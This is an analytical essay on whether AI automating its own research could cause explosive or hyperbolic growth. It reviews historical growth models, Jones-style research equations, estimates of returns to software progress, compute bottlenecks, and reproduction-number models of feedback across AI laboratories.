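Neither sector's growth rate ever rises, but the growth rate of the whole economy rises more than eighteenfold in the first century, while the economy itself little more than doubles. Someone who had only the totals for that century might well fit a hyperbola to them. The overall growth rate stops rising once the new sector is nearly the whole economy.

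AI could produce the same pattern. In a comment on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to overall growth, and it adds about ten points a year or two later.

Hanson's growth modes are less clear-cut than their names suggest. When he used a simple sum of exponentials, he needed four, including one with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. His three-mode version removes that one by making the transition to industry gradual, but industry then becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020. The industrial mode's doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. By Roodman's figures, world output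 took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Hanson also used the earlier jumps to estimate the next one. If it were as large as those, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. One method of estimating the date of the jump gave 1976 or 1996, both past when he revised the paper in 2000. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century.

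Growth by jumps can lead to a singularity, as Roodman points out in a comment under Garfinkel's post. If each mode lasts for nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, a mode that doubles every 6.3 years lasts 57 years, the next less than five months, and the one after that about 22 hours. All the modes after the first would together take less than five months. One or two more jumps would therefore only make growth faster, but if the jumps continued on this schedule, output would become infinite in finite time. History contains two or three jumps, which is far too few to tell whether they would continue this way.

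### Doubtful early data and the break in the twentieth century

Nearly all of the argument about the shape of growth before 1500 depends on poor data. Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, describes the atlas's figures before 1500 as "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones themselves jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

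Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found almost no archaeological evidence that growth was hyperbolic before the Industrial Revolution. A single change around that time explained the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth did. His main conclusion, however, was that people know very little about growth before modern times.

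Kremer had anticipated some of this. He argued that random errors in the population figures should make his pattern harder to find, and three other sets of estimates gave similar results. That is a fair defence against random error but not against guesses that share a common source.

Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were unreliable, but he thought that discarding them removed evidence on both sides, since it dropped an apparent acceleration as well as a stretch of slow growth that had counted against the hyperbola. He thought three exponentials were a terrible fit to the more reliable data after 1500. But Roodman's own results for part of that period look more like a break with the past than a smooth curve. He fitted his model to the years before 1820 and found that output in 1820 was at about the 95th percentile of what it predicted. The next two data points, 1870 and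 1913, were also unexpectedly high.

The hyperbolic pattern failed in the twentieth century, which is much better documented. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman. On Kremer's slope, it should have reached 2.8% by 1990. World output fit the pattern better, but since 1990 it has grown more slowly than Roodman's model predicts. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, describes economic growth as roughly constant since 1900.

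Kremer attributes the break to people becoming richer and having fewer children. Better technology no longer led to a larger population, and so no longer led to proportionally more inventors. This ended the feedback loop without any shortage of food or land. Davidson's report describes how AI could restore it. If machines could replace human workers well enough, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output, and some of the machines could do research. Parents' decisions about family size would then no longer limit the number of researchers.

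## How strong the feedback from AI to AI research is

If AI researchers replaced the human inventors in Kremer's model, growth would keep accelerating only if the extra researchers sped up progress more than the rising difficulty of further improvements slowed it.

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency.

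The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is ½, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers repeat some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. AI agents may have the same problem. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more computing power and agents a company puts on a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets.

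The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is ½, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. For A to grow exponentially, the number of researchers must also grow exponentially, at β/λ times the growth rate of A.

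For chips, the figures of Bloom and his co-authors imply that β was about a fifth of λ.

### Letting AI supply the labour

Suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power C that runs it, multiplied by its efficiency:

L = CA

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

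This is the power-law equation again, with a feedback exponent of 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty. Computing power appears only in the constant, so a one-time tenfold increase in a company's chips speeds up the curve without changing its shape.

β is ½ throughout the table. If human labour stayed constant, each doubling of efficiency would then take 41% longer than the one before, whatever λ is.

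| λ | Exponent with AI labour | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 19% longer |
| ½ | 1 | 1 | the same |
| ¾ | 1.25 | 1.5 | 16% shorter |

The third column, λ/β, is the measure that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It is the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double the total effort they have put in. It is above 1 exactly when 1 + λ − β is, so either measure can be used to tell whether growth will speed up.

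Growth can accelerate by different amounts even when r is the same, because the exponent can differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the exponent is 1.1. After ten doublings, the doubling time has fallen to 71% of its original length in the first case and 50% in the second.

The calculations above assume that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, a 1% gain in AI efficiency raises total labour by less than 1%. If AI supplies a share s of the labour, the exponent is 1 + sλ − β, which exceeds 1 only when s is greater than 1/r. In the last row of the table, this threshold is two-thirds. If AI matched the human researchers' output in that case, it would double the labour and make progress about 70% faster, but the exponent would still be below 1 because AI would supply only half the labour.

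### Returns to software research so far

Nobody can observe λ and β separately, but their ratio, r, is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every nine, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how fast efficiency has grown in different fields. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For the computer game Dota, it halved every 25 days, though over a much shorter period. Across algorithms of all kinds, nearly half of the families researchers examined had hardly improved on large problems over several decades.

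Eth and Davidson considered language models the most relevant case. Training efficiency for these models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which probably understates software progress because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training. The amount of text a dollar buys from models of equal quality doubled every 3.6 months, but this probably overstates software progress because hardware also got cheaper and profit margins shrank. Eth and Davidson therefore chose a doubling time between the two, about six months. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

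The conclusion is less certain than the six-month figure suggests. Staff numbers at leading AI companies, a rough measure of research effort, doubled every 7.6 to 12 months at the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues cite. If efficiency doubled every six months, r is between 1.3 and 2. But the eight-month estimate for training had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months r is between 0.5 and 0.9.

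Past gains may also have depended on growing computing power, because many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. An analyst who compares old and new methods at the larger scale will measure a fourfold gain, but if computing power had stayed fixed at the smaller scale, developers would have gained only 10%.

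An explosion driven by software alone would happen without growth in computing, so estimates of this kind can overstate r. Davidson accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. A company that tested the technique when it was new would record 1.1, and its figures wouldn't include the later gains from larger training runs. The argument depends on that guess, and Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would test it.

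Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers have found algorithms that suit large scales because they expected more computing power every year. If computing power stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they had, which would favour an explosion.

### Adding up several loops

The equation with AI labour treats AI progress as an increase in the number of equally good researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method that also allows for AI getting cleverer. They draw the process as a set of arrows, each with an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities of the arrows in each loop to get the loop's strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops. If the total is above 1, growth in efficiency speeds up by itself.

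Their basic model has two loops. In the first, the current level of efficiency directly affects the pace of further improvement. In the second, efficiency affects AI capability, which in turn affects the pace. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the pace by 0.5%. It also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by 0.2%. The second loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the two loops total 0.9, so growth slows down. If each 1% of capability raised the pace by 0.3% instead, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up.

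Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case. The direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI labour a strength of λ, and these add up to the exponent 1 + λ − β.

The elasticities along a loop multiply, so one low elasticity weakens the whole loop. For example, AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose training has two steps that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, and it can never fall below 1 unless AI improves the other step as well. The improved step then makes up only 9% of the cost, so a further 1% gain there raises overall efficiency by 0.09%, compared with 0.5% at the start. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because the total elasticity can be above 1 for a while and then drop.

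The abilities that speed up AI research may also differ from the ones that matter elsewhere, so a total above 1 for algorithmic efficiency doesn't guarantee that general ability will accelerate too.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three numbers that must be larger than 1.

The first is the return to research, the same ratio of growth rates as r. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort, counting people and the computing power for experiments, triples too, so the return is about 1.

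Another of the three is how much capability rises with efficiency. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, models gain about 6.5 points each time training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for a tenfold increase. The same figures apply to efficiency if an efficiency gain raises capability as much as an equal increase in computation.

They had almost no evidence on the remaining factor, how much research effort rises with capability, so they calculated how large it would have to be. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point gain on the index must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

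They then roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its programming tool Claude Code. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6.

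For example, 14 points at 15% each compound to a 7.1-fold rise in research productivity, while 14 points at 9% each compound to a 3.3-fold rise. In the second case, AI would supply a little under half of what the research needs to keep its growth rate steady, and more staff and chips would have to make up the remaining factor of about two. Both have been growing fast enough for AI capability growth to speed up for now, even though the feedback isn't strong enough to sustain the speed-up.

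The 9% figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated their gains. If AI had made them only twice as productive, the figure would be 4.4% per point.

On the other hand, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half of the time and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. If the total gain was fourfold and the gain per point rose linearly from zero, each of the latest points would add about 17%, which is above the threshold. If the total gain was only twofold, each would add about 9%.

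The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. In the next table, research effort still triples every year, but the estimates of efficiency growth differ. All of these estimates except the six-month doubling time come from Cunningham and colleagues' review. "Pretraining" is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
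|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the figure in the calibration | 3× | 1 | 15% |
| Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time | 4× | 1.3 | 12% |
| All stages of development, highest estimate | 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, a 9% gain in engineers' productivity per point would be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The finding that it isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on a cautious estimate of efficiency growth as well as a generous one of engineers' productivity.

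The calibration also leaves out revenue. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that includes this loop but don't put numbers into it, and they expect loops through the wider economy to be slower. Revenue at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year. Suppose a company's revenue triples while its models gain 14 points, and the better models cause the whole increase. Each point then raises revenue by about 8%. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives this loop a strength of about 0.5, and adding the 0.6 from research brings the total just above 1. This estimate is surely too high, because some of the new revenue would come from customers discovering models that already existed. Companies also pay for most of their chips with investors' money, and factories can't double their output on demand.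 Even so, a software loop with a strength below 1 could be part of a larger loop with a strength above 1.

### Whether computing power holds research back

AI research consists largely of experiments, which need computing power. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may have to wait for their experiments to run.

How serious this is depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing experiments with more or better thinking, for example by choosing more carefully which experiments to run. When σ is below 1, they can do so only up to a point. The table shows total research effort when computing power stays at 1, labour grows from 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

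| Research labour | Effort if σ is 0.5 | Effort if σ is 1 | Effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

In the first case, even unlimited AI labour would only double research effort. Research would follow its old curve at up to twice the speed, so progress would be faster but not more explosive.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight in research, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since a fixed number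 of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

One study tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during those years. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

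Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as the leading models grow. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than computing got cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

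The same 27 observations thus support an explosion under one assumption and rule it out under the other, and the data can't do much to settle which assumption is better. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as the computing used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge this problem, which is a serious weakness because that number is one of the two inputs in the second estimate. A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts final training runs at only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

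More efficient algorithms might relieve the shortage. Eth and Davidson point out that such algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs in the past, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model this doesn't help, because better algorithms make the leading models more powerful to the same degree, and the experiments have to grow with them. Researchers can avoid this only if they get better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. AI might well improve at this, but neither estimate allows for it.

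A direct test would be to give some research teams more labour and others more computing power, and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

The writer Ramez Naam also used Cunningham and colleagues' model, but concluded in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Comparing 9% with 15% implies that it needs to be only 1.7 times stronger.

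If the threshold stays at 15% and the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak to reach it, each index point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, that compounds to a 1.3- to 1.6-fold increase, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. The disagreement is therefore about how much an AI system that helps engineers also helps research as a whole.

There are good reasons to think it helps much less. Engineers' time is only one input, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that research output usually rises less than the productivity of the people doing it. In their model, an input's share of spending determines how much it matters. If labour is a third of the cost of research, roughly the share one estimate found for developing leading models, quadrupling the work each person does raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is 2.9% per point,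 which makes the loop about five times too weak. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With the same labour share, a twofold gain gives 1.5% per point, which makes the loop about ten times too weak.

A second calculation with the same model gives similar numbers. Estimates of the trade-off between better AI and more AI imply that a one-point gain on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If a tenth of the research budget goes to running AI researchers, a point raises total research effort by 1.5% to 3%, the same range that Naam's gap implies. By this calculation, the loop couldn't sustain itself until companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI. However, the trade-off estimates date from 2023, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research budgets goes to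 running AI. That share is rising fast at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The two results are closer than they look. Cunningham and colleagues get the 9% by accepting a survey answer they believe is too high, to show that even this falls short. With more realistic inputs, their model gives a gap about as large as the one Naam reports. Naam also doubts that benchmark scores measure research ability well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the time horizons inferred from the capabilities index with OpenAI's figures for its own internal work. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long.

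Naam's estimate is for the feedback loop as it is now, with people still doing much of the research. It is a poor guide to a laboratory where AI does everything, because labour's share of spending would then be the share spent on running AI. Naam argues that even full autonomy wouldn't produce a runaway explosion, but he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

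### What a local measurement can establish

Even if better data showed that the total elasticity was 1.2, well above the threshold, that would not establish that growth was heading for a singularity, because Ord's blow-up condition covers every level of A. For the same reason, an elasticity of 0.8 would not rule one out.

In each of two invented cases, the elasticity changes when A reaches 1,000, and an analyst who measured it before then would predict the wrong outcome. In the first, the elasticity is 1.2 while A rises from 1 to 1,000 and 0.8 afterwards. The growth rate rises for ten doublings, which would look like the start of a hyperbola, but then it falls, and A never becomes infinite. In the second, the elasticity is 0.8 at first and 1.2 afterwards. The growth rate falls for ten doublings and then rises, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

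The elasticity is quite likely to change in AI research. It could fall when experiments become the main constraint or when AI has used up the easy improvements, and rise when AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. Ord suggests also considering how quickly and how far developers can shorten each round of improvement. Even with that included, small differences near the threshold lead to completely different outcomes in the models, and the measurements are rough.

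A local measurement is much more useful for predicting the next few doublings. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, is a local property, so it continues for as long as the elasticity stays above 1. At an elasticity of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, AI would be a thousand times as efficient and its growth rate would have quadrupled, whether or not the curve would ever reach infinity.

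## Why fast progress need not feed on itself

A laboratory that triples its staff and its chips will usually progress faster, even if its AI systems contribute nothing to the research. Burtsev sets out a model that separates this kind of speed from feedback. It uses his logarithmic measure of capability, x, which rises as the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls. Four quantities determine how fast x rises. (Here r is not Eth and Davidson's ratio, and σ is not the elasticity of substitution.)

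| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | The baseline pace of research, which depends on staff, money and computing power |
| a | How much a gain in x would raise research productivity if developers could use all of the extra help |
| χ | The share of that help that survives the development process and reaches later systems |
| σ | How much the same gain lowers research productivity because the remaining improvements are harder |

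Suppose AI improves enough to cut the cost of each task by 1%. If a is 2, the better AI could make research 2% more productive. If χ is 0.6, only 1.2% of this gets through. If σ is 1, the improvement has also made further progress 1% harder. The reproduction number is

R = χa/σ = (0.6 × 2)/1 = 1.2

With the same AI and a χ of 0.4, R would be 0.8. Developers lose some of the AI's help when its code fails tests, when they can't run a proposed experiment safely, or when a good idea never makes it into the next model. Burtsev stresses that χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high at a company whose staff check and merge the AI's work efficiently, and low where agents work alone but most of their code is rejected. χ can also fall as the AI does more work, if reviewers or experiments can't keep up.

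### Following one improvement

If a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, its better AI helps more with research, but the next improvements are harder to find. If R is 1, the two effects cancel, so the laboratory continues at its old pace and keeps its lead. If R is below 1, the extra difficulty outweighs the extra help, so the laboratory progresses more slowly than it would have without the discovery, and its lead shrinks. If R is above 1, the lead grows.

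In the simplest case, each round of development multiplies the lead by R.

| Rounds | R = 0.8 | R = 1 | R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 | 6.19 |

After ten rounds, about 11% of the lead remains in the first case, and in the last case the lead has grown about sixfold. Burtsev's model runs in continuous time and includes a delay before an improvement helps with research. He proves that the threshold for R is still 1 however long the delay is, although the delay affects how fast a lead grows. The proof covers small leads over a period when the four quantities change slowly. It doesn't show that capability will grow without limit once R passes 1.

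### Why speed drops out

Burtsev's equation for the pace of progress is

dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ(x)

where f(x) falls as the easier improvements run out, and Φ(x) rises as better AI helps more. (Because of the delay, Φ really depends on x a short time earlier.) Taking logarithms gives

ln(dx/dt) = ln r + ln f(x) + Φ(x)

When x rises slightly, ln f(x) falls at the rate σ and Φ(x) rises at the rate χa, while ln r stays the same. Whether the pace rises or falls therefore depends only on whether χa is larger than σ. Doubling r through more money, computing or staff doubles the pace at every level of x and leaves R unchanged. If we ignore the delay, this is an ordinary speed-up, in which x follows the same curve twice as fast.

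Tadepalli reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI gradually takes over research tasks. His conditions for an explosion don't depend on the number of human researchers or the stock of chips.

The next table compares two hypothetical laboratories, ignoring delays. The well-funded one starts with ten times the baseline pace of the small one, but its R is 0.8, while the small one's is 1.2. σ is 1 for both. The growth rates in the table are instantaneous.

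| Year | Well-funded: efficiency | Growth rate per year | Small: efficiency | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 243 | 33% | 3.1 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 3,125 | 20% | 13 | 17% |
| 30 | 16,807 | 14% | 98 | 25% |
| 40 | 59,049 | 11% | 3,125 | 50% |
| 45 | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 100% |

The laboratory without self-amplifying feedback is ahead for 45 years. The small laboratory's feedback amplifies gains from the first day, but its growth rate rises only from 10% to 12.5% in ten years, a change that noisy data could easily hide. If the feedback continued unchanged, the small laboratory's efficiency would become infinite in year 50.

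### Fast progress with R below 1

The well-funded laboratory slows down because its baseline pace is fixed. If its staff and chips grew quickly enough, its growth rate could stay constant or even rise while R remained at 0.8. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how this could happen across the industry. Comparable improvements may take more and more work yet arrive sooner, because more people and machines are working on them and can reuse one another's results. The paper cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code goes into training new models.

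Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, therefore uses a stricter test for recursive self-improvement than speed. Each system must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, either because it needs less work for a similar-sized improvement or because it gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. This is close to requiring an R above 1, because equal steps in x take less and less research when R is above 1.

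The result of Sunehag's test can depend on whether an analyst counts human or machine work. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and one unit of computing, while the next takes 500 hours and three units. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, the second improvement arrives in half the time. An analyst who counts only researchers' hours would see a strong feedback loop, while one who counts only computing would see research getting harder.

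### Passing 1 without visible acceleration

If r is constant and there is no delay, the pace of progress falls while R is below 1 and rises while it is above 1. So progress is slowest when R passes 1. Anyone who waited for progress to become faster than before would notice the change late, or possibly not at all.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, amplifying gains have little visible effect on the pace of progress. R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and then falls. If we ignore the half-year delay, his equations imply that R stays above 1, meaning that gains amplify, for nearly five years. Over that period, the pace rises from about 2.5% below its starting level to 0.7% below, and it never returns to that level.

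Growth in staff and computing would make the change even harder to see. If these inputs, r, are rising by 50% a year, a 2% increase in the pace of progress at constant r will barely show.

### When more computing changes R

Speed is separate from amplification only if r multiplies everything equally. Extra computing would break this separation if it relieved a bottleneck on how much researchers could use AI's help. Burtsev acknowledges that more computing could raise χ or a, or shorten development cycles.

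Suppose research needs both labour and experiments, and neither can easily replace the other (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5). If labour is 4 and computing for experiments is 1, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by only 0.2%, because most of the new ideas can't be tested right away. Buying enough computing to raise it to 4 makes research effort 2.5 times as large, and a further 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.5%. If better AI helps only by adding labour, this stronger feedback raises R from, say, 0.5 to 1.25.

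With other assumptions, the same purchase leaves R unchanged or lowers it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing to the power 0.45. Quadrupling computing then makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, but an extra 1% of labour still speeds it up by 0.55%, so R stays the same. If the two inputs replace each other easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, quadrupling computing in the earlier example lowers R by a quarter, because progress then depends less on labour. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of this elasticity conflict, so it is unclear whether more computing raises or lowers R.

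In Tadepalli's task model, extra chips can temporarily change the strength of the feedback, but not whether growth eventually explodes. However, the chips in that model only run AI researchers. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, which is the most likely bottleneck.

The revenue loop described earlier also undoes the separation, because it makes r depend on x. Suppose χa is 0.8, σ is 1, and a 1% fall in costs also leads a company to expand its baseline research by 0.3%. The total effect on productivity is 0.8 + 0.3 − 1, or 0.1%, so gains amplify even though R is still 0.8. This sum leaves out the time it takes to raise money and install chips.

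Past acceleration is hard to explain for the same reason. According to Tadepalli's post, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers get more from AI has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for them, and that counting this computing power lowers AI's share to less than half. But if the company buys more chips because AI helps its researchers, some of the chips' effect is also part of the feedback loop.

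Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include research spending in a model of the whole economy. Research in one sector raises research productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They calibrated the model to trends in AI progress but call it simple, so the result is better evidence that several feedback loops can combine than that a singularity would arrive within six years.

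### How a self-amplifying period ends

Even strong feedback may stop amplifying gains as research gets harder. Burtsev assumes that each approach to building AI has a limit, X, and that hardening is inversely proportional to the distance left:

σ = β/(X − x)

In Burtsev's scenarios, β is 2 and X is 1. When half the distance to the limit remains, σ is 4, and when a tenth remains, it is 20. Burtsev proves that if better AI can add only a limited amount to research productivity at each step, R must fall below 1 before x reaches the limit. This result depends on assuming a limit at which hardening becomes infinite. If σ stayed constant, R could remain above 1 indefinitely.

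He then simulates four strengths of feedback. In each simulation, χ starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as AI improves. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence at a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at x = 0.8. The values of R below follow from his formula.

| Value of a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
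|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback can save a lot of time even if it never amplifies anything. When a is 0.5, R never rises above 0.18, yet ASI arrives about 22 years earlier than without feedback. When a is 3, R falls below 1 at x = 0.3, well before AGI, but ASI arrives 71 years earlier than without feedback. Most of those 71 years come from feedback that offsets the growing difficulty of research without outweighing it. When a is 15, R is still about 1.5 at ASI and falls below 1 afterwards.

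None of these dates is a forecast. Burtsev set the 24 years to match expert surveys, which put the median date for AGI or a similar milestone around 2050. He chose the other numbers, including both thresholds, to show different kinds of behaviour.

When one period ends, another could follow. A new architecture or training method could move the limit X outwards, which would lower σ and raise R at once. AI progress might then go through several bursts, each ending when researchers had exhausted the gains from the latest approach.

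### Several laboratories together

Gains can also spread between companies through published papers, shared software, staff who change jobs, and customers' access to a rival's models. Burtsev extends the reproduction number to a group of laboratories by adding the help each gets from the others.

Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7. Each also helps the other, so a lead of 1 at one produces a lead of 0.5 at the other in the next round. Laboratory A makes a discovery that gives it a lead of 1, and Laboratory B starts with none. After one round, A has 0.7 and B has 0.5. After two rounds, A has 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.74.

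| Rounds | A, with sharing | B, with sharing | A, without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.03 |

Their combined lead eventually grows by a steady 20% a round, so the pair's reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2. This is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of each laboratory's own feedback and the help it gets from the other. Burtsev proves that the threshold is again 1, assuming no delays.

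The help has to go both ways. If A's advances reach B but B's don't reach A, the pair's reproduction number stays at 0.7, however much B learns. With an R of 0.7 each, the pair passes 1 when the product of the two transfers exceeds 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Transfers of 0.9 in one direction and 0.11 in the other would be just enough. A regulator who measured each company separately would find both below the threshold and miss the amplification between them.

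The equations may overstate what sharing adds. If B would have made A's discovery by itself a few weeks later, learning it from A saves B only those weeks. The model has no separate term for duplicated work.

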